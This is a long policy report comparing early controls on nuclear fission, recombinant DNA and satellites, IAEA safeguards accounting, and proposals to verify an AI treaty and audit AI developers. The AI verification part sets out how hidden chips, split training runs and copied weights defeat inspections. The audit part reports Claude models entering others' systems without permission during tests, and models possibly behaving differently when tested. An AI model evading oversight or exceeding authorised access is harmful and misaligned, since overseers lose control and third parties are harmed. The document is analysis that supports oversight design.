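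The best-known limit barred researchers from growing more than 10 litres of bacteria carrying DNA "known to make harmful products" unless NIH's advisory committee approved special equipment and precautions. Industrial production needs far larger volumes, so this cap came closest to restraining companies. But it did not cover DNA thought to be harmless, and some laboratories argued that they could contain larger volumes safely.

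Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. A laboratory that broke them would lose its NIH funding, but most companies had no such funding. NIH had considered refusing to fund any of this research, but it knew that others could continue with money from elsewhere. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, met industry representatives three weeks before issuing the guidelines and hoped that companies would adopt them voluntarily. NIH also planned to ask journals to have authors describe their containment measures, which would put pressure on academics but not on a company that kept its results secret.

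Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers led attempts to extend the rules to everyone, but none of the bills passed. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and new evidence weakened the case for them. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. A few places passed their own laws. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, passed an ordinance in 1977 that bound companies as well as universities.

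NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with K-12. It had planned for such changes by promising to review the rules at least once a year, and it had preferred guidelines to legislation partly because Congress would take longer to change a law. Collingridge's advice to choose measures that are easy to correct worked well here. The 10-litre threshold remains in a milder form, and Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines* still lists larger cultures as a separate category.

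The guidelines may even have helped one company. Rules that bind only publicly funded laboratories can push a field towards private ones. Genentech, founded in April 1976, was racing university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. Its collaborators built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines restricted less than copying natural human DNA. A Harvard team working with natural DNA had to travel to a P4 laboratory at a British military research centre. Genentech announced its success in September 1978, and Eli Lilly began selling the insulin in the early 1980s.

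No company gained control of genetic engineering, but patent licensing explains this better than the guidelines do. Stanford University and the University of California owned the patents on the basic method of joining and copying DNA. They licensed it to anyone who would pay, and more than 400 companies did. If they had sold exclusive rights to one company, the guidelines would not have stopped it from charging its rivals whatever it liked.

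### Satellites: keeping AT&T from owning the system

Satellites are the only case here in which a company was clearly about to take the lead. In 1960 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental satellite, and it planned to follow this quickly with a commercial system. Whalen's *Communications Satellites* says the request surprised the government, which had no policy for deciding it.

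Communications satellites had large commercial prospects. John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had estimated in the mid-1950s that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, carried 36 and cost $30 million to $50 million. But AT&T had no rockets, so NASA agreed to launch the company's satellite, Telstar, at AT&T's expense. NASA also paid RCA and Hughes Aircraft to develop alternatives.

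Some senators wanted the government to own the whole satellite system. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*, Senator Robert Kerr, allied with AT&T, RCA and other companies, proposed private ownership instead. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985), the former staff director of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee remembered antitrust as the main issue. Senator Estes Kefauver led a filibuster against the bill, but the Senate voted to end the debate.

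The compromise was Comsat, a private company with strict limits on who could control it. Under the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, telephone and telegraph companies could together own no more than half of its voting shares. They elected six of its 15 directors, and no company could vote for more than three. Other shareholders, none of whom could own more than 10 per cent of the shares, elected another six. The president appointed the remaining three. The FCC had to ensure that every authorised telephone and telegraph company had fair access to the satellites and that their customers benefited from lower costs.

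These limits had some effect. AT&T became Comsat's largest shareholder, with about 29 per cent, but Comsat rejected a joint satellite design from AT&T and RCA and chose one from Hughes. Comsat launched it as Early Bird in April 1965. According to Whalen, Early Bird provided almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at about a tenth of the price. Most of that saving came from the technology, so AT&T's own system might also have been cheap to run. But AT&T would have had less reason to undercut the cables it partly owned.

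Other countries joined through Intelsat, an international organisation set up in August 1964 to own the satellites. The United States held a majority share at first, and Comsat managed the system. Intelsat therefore took leverage away from AT&T and gave much of it to the US government, which soon used it. In 1968 France and Germany asked NASA to launch two communications satellites called Symphonie. NASA refused because President Johnson's policy was to support only the single global system. The French and Germans had no rockets of their own, so they had to wait. Officials in Washington softened their position once European rockets were in development, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

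The arrangement lasted for decades. Private competitors entered Intelsat's international market in the 1980s. In 2000 Congress passed a law to open the market and privatise Intelsat, which became a private company the following year. By then, competition from several rivals and from fibre-optic cables kept its prices down.

### Article VI: states answer for their companies

While Comsat was getting started, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over whether private companies should operate in space. A Soviet draft would have reserved all space activity "solely and exclusively" for states. The Americans, with AT&T and Comsat in mind, wanted companies to take part.

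Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union and the United States. Companies may operate in space, but each state is internationally responsible for what its companies do there and must authorise and continually supervise them. The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) calls this a unique innovation in international law because it reaffirmed the primacy of states, as the Soviets wanted, while letting the Americans develop a private industry. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) shows that negotiators had been preparing for several years. They could build on a non-binding declaration of principles that the UN General Assembly had adopted unanimously in 1963.

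The Outer Space Treaty came early enough to shape the industry, because private companies had not yet launched anything into orbit on their own rockets. But it left supervision to each state. The law blog Ground Based Space Matters argues that Article VI does not by itself restrict American companies, because it has no direct force in US law until Congress legislates. Congress did not create a licensing system for private launches until 1984.

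Article VI also covers only who is responsible for a company's conduct, not what the company may charge or which customers it may refuse. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, can comply fully and still gain leverage over the governments that rely on it. A state might supervise its leading company leniently if it expects to share the benefits.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who acted, and when | What companies could do before | What companies could do after | What followed |
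|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Congress, in 1946, about a decade before commercial power | Work for the army under contract | Work for the Commission under contract; own licensed reactors from 1954 | The state kept control of the material, but companies obtained a cap on liability |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists in 1974 and NIH in 1976, before any products | Almost anything | Almost anything, unless they took NIH money or worked in a place with its own law | NIH relaxed the rules, and a competitive industry grew |
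| Satellites | Congress in 1962, weeks after Telstar's launch | Own a system, if the FCC agreed and NASA launched it | Own part of Comsat and use its satellites on equal terms | AT&T did not control the system, but the US government gained leverage over its allies |
| Private activity in space | States, in 1967, before private companies launched satellites on their own rockets | Operate under whatever national rules existed | Operate with a state's authorisation and supervision | Private industry grew, and states remained responsible for it |

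The satellite case best supports the claim that early control can stop a company from setting the terms. AT&T had the money, the technology and a plan, but Congress prevented it from owning the system. In the nuclear case, Congress transferred the plants from the army to a civilian agency, so it did not have to take anything important from a powerful company. In biology, companies stayed largely free of such control, so their failure to dominate governments is little evidence about its effects.

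The two governments that kept control also had something companies needed. Truman's government owned the uranium plants, and Kennedy's owned the rockets. A government that wanted to copy either law for AI would first have to find something the leading companies cannot do without. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but private companies make those too.

### What three cases cannot show

Judging whether early control worked requires knowing what companies would have done without it, and each outcome has a plausible explanation other than early control. Early power reactors were expensive and unprofitable, so companies might have left nuclear fission to the government even if Congress had allowed them to own it. AT&T already faced antitrust law and an FCC that regulated its prices, and either might have restrained a satellite monopoly later. Genetic engineering needed so little equipment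 that hundreds of companies could enter the field.

The choice of cases also favours early control. People remember the Atomic Energy Act and Asilomar because somebody acted early and no company took over. A fair test would include technologies that governments left alone, such as aviation. The Wright brothers patented their method of controlling an aircraft and spent years suing competitors, which gave them considerable leverage over the young American industry. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the government had a strong reason to act, and it removed most of this leverage fairly easily by pressing manufacturers to share their patents.

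All three cases are also mainly American and come from a period of about 30 years when the US government paid for much of the country's advanced research. They cannot show whether early control would work for a government that pays for little of the research or has no leading companies of its own.

Better evidence would come from comparing places that regulated the same technology differently, as Britain and the United States did with genetic engineering. From 1978, British law required companies as well as universities to notify the authorities of their experiments, while American companies outside places like Cambridge, Massachusetts, could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines. Historians could check whether British officials learned about dangerous work sooner than American officials did, and whether they found it easier to refuse companies' requests. The larger size of the American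 industry would not be enough to show that regulation made the difference, because American start-ups also had much more venture capital.

Negotiation records would also help. If companies were setting the terms, the records should show officials accepting conditions they disliked because they had no other supplier. The 1957 liability cap comes close, since Congress acted after companies threatened to stay out. To test early control properly, researchers would have to choose many technologies before anyone knew how each would turn out, then check whether such concessions were rarer where binding rules came first.

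AI will be harder to study this way. The same few companies sell nearly the same models in most countries, so a strict rule in one large market can change what they do everywhere, and a country without rules may benefit from another country's rules.

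## Can inspectors detect a violation in time?

The advisers behind the 1946 plan expected inspectors to fail if governments could lawfully run dangerous nuclear plants. Governments have run such plants anyway, and IAEA inspectors have checked for more than half a century that nobody takes material from them for bombs. The inspectors have been fairly good at monitoring the sites that governments declare and much worse at finding undeclared ones. Undeclared AI sites would probably be even harder to find.

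The inspectors' authority comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, in return for access to civilian technology. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year. These safeguards cover only selected facilities in the five weapon states, and only particular facilities and materials in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty.

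### How nuclear safeguards work

A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. Operators keep accounts of everything that enters, leaves or stays on the site. Inspectors compare these accounts with the government's reports, count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record whether anyone has moved one. An operator might still falsify the records, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or replace real fuel with dummies, so inspectors also measure radiation to check that fuel is genuine.

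The IAEA sets its targets in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also has goals for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of that amount, based on how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss | Time needed to make bomb parts |
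|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | One month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year | 3–12 months |

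These times pessimistically assume that the government has already built and tested everything else it needs. If so, it could finish making the parts from separated plutonium before the inspectors' one-month deadline. The IAEA allows itself more time in countries where it has concluded that there is no secret nuclear work.

### What accounting can detect

Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which then moves through the plant as liquid and powder. Operators have to measure it, and no measurement is exact, so the accounts and the measurements rarely agree even when the operators are honest. Accountants call the difference "material unaccounted for".

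Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error, or typical measurement error, of 1 per cent, which is 80 kg. Inspectors who investigated every shortfall would constantly accuse honest operators, so they set the alarm at a level that an honest plant would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. That level is 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. But if someone took exactly 132 kg, the alarm would sound only half the time, because a measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.65 standard errors larger. Accounting alone can therefore reliably detect only losses above about 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

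The result depends little on the choice of 95 per cent. The IAEA counts 90 per cent as a high probability of detection, and by that standard the figure is still 234 kg. If someone took one significant quantity over the year, the alarm would have about a 6 per cent chance of sounding, compared with 5 per cent if nobody took anything.

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a similar calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, then being planned, and arrived at 246 kg. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisited that estimate and found that the expected measurement uncertainty was still 1 per cent.

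Inspectors can narrow the gap by balancing the accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. The table applies the same formula to plants of three sizes, leaving out the extra error from measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment.

| Plutonium handled in a year | Smallest loss reliably detected with one balance a year | Smallest sudden loss reliably detected with weekly balances |
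|---|---|---|
| 250 kg | 8 kg | 0.2 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 264 kg | 5 kg |
| 30,000 kg | 990 kg | 19 kg |

The measurement error grows with the size of the plant, while the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) studied two facilities that the government was planning in the 2000s, roughly matching the smallest and largest in the table. It concluded that ordinary accounting would probably be enough for the small one, but that the large one would need new methods.

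At the 8,000 kg plant, weekly balances would expose the sudden loss of a significant quantity, but not a slow loss of 150 grams a week. Inspectors could add up the weekly results to look for a trend. If each week's errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 37 kg over the year. But if the errors had a common cause, such as a badly calibrated tank, they would accumulate, and the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would again be 264 kg.

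Frequent balances are also hard to carry out. Lyman notes that emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so nobody could do it every week. Inspectors instead use near-real-time accounting, using instruments to estimate how much plutonium is in the equipment while the plant runs. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, a 2014 paper for an IAEA symposium, explains that this method was adopted at four large Japanese plants because standard accounting would not have given high confidence of detecting a loss in time.

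The IAEA planned to balance the plutonium accounts at Rokkasho every seven to ten days. According to PNNL, it also installed about 70 cameras and instruments that follow the liquid through 92 vessels, and arranged to have inspectors on site at all times. Anyone removing plutonium would have to evade these measures as well as the accounting. The combination must be much better than accounting alone, though it is hard to say by how much. Lyman, a critic of commercial plutonium use, had found no report claiming that the system would meet the IAEA's goals. The system has not yet been tested in full commercial production because the plant's completion date has slipped repeatedly (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

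Accidents at other plants suggest how slowly operators can notice a loss. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, into a sealed part of the building. The accounting staff were the first to suspect a problem, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the plutonium accounts were 69 kg short by 1994. The operator then spent more than two years and $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment to bring the shortfall below 10 kg. Nobody has shown that plutonium was stolen in either case, but inspectors would have had trouble ruling out theft.

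### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers, and they discovered a secret weapons programme that had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

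Iraq enriched uranium mainly with enormous electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. The 1946 board had worried that cheats would use a principle unknown to the inspectors, but Iraq avoided detection with one that was considered obsolete.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and build one bomb before the outside world could react. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but that might have been months later. The war stopped the work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

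*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes the failure partly to inspectors mechanically checking declared facilities. The IAEA responded by trying to establish whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, under which governments report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors also began swabbing surfaces, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone.

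The protocol binds only countries that accept it. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 136 states by about 2021. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added closer monitoring there for a time. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every secret site.

Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. When the IAEA finds a violation, or cannot rule one out, its board informs member states and the UN, and governments decide what to do. In 1992, IAEA inspectors' analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and years of negotiation followed. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the first clear warning.

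### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it.

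Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that same year, 17 years after the convention came into force.

Inspectors could have asked to visit the Soviet bioweapons plant in Sverdlovsk, but they might not have learned much. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can destroy a culture before visitors arrive. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators and feared that they would expose companies' secrets. Inspectors of AI would face both problems, since the same chips can run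 permitted or forbidden work, and developers guard their models closely.

### How inspectors might check an AI treaty

Two studies cover most of the proposed methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that governments could start physical inspections immediately but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the draft treaty against superintelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They described six layers of verification, each of which could detect violations on its own once fully developed. Three depend on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity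 use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

| Method | Could governments use it now? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at data centres | Yes, if inspectors have access | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Yes | Staff who are loyal or afraid |
| Satellite images | Yes, for large data centres | Small or disguised sites |
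| Tracking new chips from the factory | Largely, but no international system exists | Smuggling, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Checking chips' locations remotely | Not yet at scale | Stolen identification keys, and chips that are switched off |
| Checking what chips are computing | No, it needs years of development | Work split among many sites, and small errors at large ones |

#### Chips and data centres

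Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they have serial numbers and inspectors can count them exactly. Production is also highly concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore expect that governments will be able to follow new chips from the factory to an approved data centre.

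Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres they identified held only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips would still have no known owner after further work.

Inspectors also need to know that the chips they see are real. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI servers to China, and that the scheme involved setting out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment runs. They also suggest that officials pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. *Hardware-Level Governance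 of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as feasible today but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Checking a chip's location remotely would be cheaper. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 km away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be slow. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and the method cannot locate chips sitting unplugged in a warehouse. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to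 require location checks on exported AI chips.

These proposals concern American export controls, which one government can enforce by blocking chip sales. Under a treaty, countries that distrust each other would have to agree on who runs the servers and who writes the chips' software.

#### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. One approach resembles nuclear accounting. The data centre's operator declares how the chips were used, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check the claims and use power meters to check whether the total is plausible. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run.

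As at a reprocessing plant, small accounting errors matter because the total is so large. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of a year's work at a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the missing 1 per cent would equal 100 chips running all year. By the draft treaty's figures, that is enough for about three training runs at its limit of 10^24 operations. At a data centre ten times larger, the missing 1 per cent would be enough for about 30.

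Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during a large training run, but send out little more than text when they are only answering users' questions. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but limit the data going in and out of the group. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because existing equipment would need only minor changes. It will become less useful if developers learn to train models with much less communication between sites.

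Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. They analyzed only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so their findings do not cover much smaller training runs.

#### People

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. The Iraqi and Soviet cases show that insiders can reveal a great deal, but that it can take a long time. Baker and colleagues consider these methods' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological programme stayed secret for years despite its enormous staff. A covert AI project might need far fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the research.

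### What defeats the checks

#### Hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the other checks do. Analysts can usually recognise a site with about 10,000 H100s in satellite images by its large cooling plant. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If an owner is actively hiding a site, nobody can rule out its existence, even if it has 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

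A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in less than two weeks. Inspectors would have to find the site within that time, though they cannot reliably tell it from an ordinary building. A treaty with such a low limit therefore depends mostly on preventing chips from disappearing.

#### Smaller training runs

A fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as training methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in 20 years as it is today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs, with a limit that experts would regularly lower. But with each reduction, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites among more ordinary buildings. Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many modest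 data centres, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that cheats with only a small hidden site would still have a reason to use larger, monitored ones. Inspectors reviewing the work at monitored sites might find a forbidden method, so cheats would at least have to choose between working slowly at the hidden site and risking discovery at a monitored one.

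#### Copied weights

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no shortfall to find, as they would if someone stole plutonium from a plant. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights inside a few very secure data centres and watch those closely. That could work for a new model whose developer cooperates, but not for weights that are already public or stolen.

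### Trials that would settle the dispute

Governments could find out how well most of these methods work before negotiating a treaty. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which testers try to defeat a system. Nuclear safeguards went through similar trials in the late 1970s, when the United States organised tests of new methods, including near-real-time accounting, at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant. More than a decade passed before inspectors there used near-real-time accounting routinely, so trials for AI would need to begin well before anyone relied on the results.

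In the most useful trial, one team would hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips in ordinary buildings in several countries, and another would search for them using satellite images, electricity records, sales documents and whatever help intelligence agencies would give. The organisers would record how many sites the searchers found, how long they took and how many buildings they wrongly identified. The present estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single analysis, in which the software missed all four small data centres in its sample. If searchers regularly found 1,000-chip sites within two weeks, the main technical objection to the draft treaty would be much weaker. If they could not find 10,000-chip sites, a low limit on training would be unenforceable against anyone who had already hidden chips.

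A separate trial would test checks on chip use. Operators of a working data centre would run permitted work and, on some days, try to disguise a forbidden training run. Some of the servers should also be fakes, to test the inspectors. Inspectors would see only what a treaty would allow. Like nuclear inspectors, they could report the smallest violation they detected 95 per cent of the time with no more than 5 per cent false alarms. Repeating the trial at larger data centres would show whether accounting for chips, like accounting for plutonium, becomes weaker as facilities grow.

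Whistleblowing is harder to test, because volunteers in an experiment do not risk prison. Historians could instead compare past secret programmes and record how many people knew about each one and how many years passed before someone revealed it.

Governments would have to repeat the technical trials every year or so with smaller clusters, because inspectors who can catch the smallest dangerous training run today may miss a smaller dangerous one next year.

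## What audits of companies can establish

An auditor of a company has an easier start than a treaty inspector, who has to search for sites that a government may be hiding. The company is known and has agreed, or is legally obliged, to let the auditor in. How useful the audit is depends on whether the auditor certifies that the company's records are true, that it followed its procedures, or that its product is safe.

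### Records, procedures and safety

Auditors can check records against other evidence. If a developer reports that its model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, an auditor can read the logs or run the test again. Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The search had missed some transcripts, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

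An auditor checks procedures by comparing what staff did with what the rules required. A security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. An auditor who tested every filter monthly would probably have found the gap much sooner than the company did.

Neither kind of check shows that a product is safe. True records cover only the dangers somebody looked for, and a company can follow inadequate procedures perfectly. An accountant who approves a bank's books confirms how much the bank has lent, but the borrowers may still default. Following procedures is good evidence of safety only where long experience has shown that they work, as it has in aviation but not yet in AI. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing"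 the risk of losing control of AI is premature. Companies make no standard claims about that risk for an outsider to confirm or refute.

### How much a clean test record proves

An auditor could test the product directly instead of relying on the company's procedures, but even a perfect result only limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it passes them all, the auditor can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

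After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say only that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. If people use it 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to about 100,000 times a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that.

| Clean tests | Failure rate the auditor can rule out | Failures a day still possible at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
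| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | Above 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Developers can automate tests, so they can run them in large numbers. In June 2026 OpenAI tried to predict a model's behaviour by simulating its release with about 1.3 million conversations. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the method could measure behaviour only down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, behaviour that rare would still occur 500 times a day.

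The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If an auditor writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, the model may pass or fail all 30 versions of a question together. In the worst case, those 3,000 tests provide no more information than 100 independent ones, and the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 100.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose one request in a million comes from someone trying to make a weapon, and the model helps every time. A random sample of 3,000 requests has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a request. Auditors therefore write dangerous requests themselves, but they learn only how the model handles the attacks they thought of, and a determined attacker will try others.

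Finally, the system has to behave the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it recognised an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, and researchers discovered it by measuring the exhaust while driving. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

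### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX passed one of the world's most demanding product approvals, and then two of the aircraft crashed within five months. Boeing had given the 737 larger engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air flight's nose down repeatedly until it crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

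By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. During development, Boeing had made the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that described the change in detail.

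Investigators for the House transportation committee found that Boeing had kept the result of a 2012 simulator test from the FAA. One of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software, and judged the outcome catastrophic. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

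Better records might have prevented the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the National Transportation Safety Board also found a fault in the safety assessment procedures. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS, an automated flight control system, and correct it within seconds. FAA guidance allowed that assumption. Boeing's simulator tests did not reproduce the sensor failure that, in both accidents, set off several alarms at once and confused the crew. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance could have approved the work.

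The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Congress changed the law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and companies face fines if managers pressure those employees. The agency may not delegate decisions about critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

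These reforms did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Safety board investigators found that workers had removed the panel during production and refitted it without four bolts. They also found that nobody had made the record that Boeing's procedures required, so an auditor who read only the existing paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

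### What the law requires of AI developers

No American AI law yet gives a regulator the FAA's power to withhold approval. Three states have passed laws for the largest developers, and only Illinois requires an independent audit.

| Law | Independent check | In force from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
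| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
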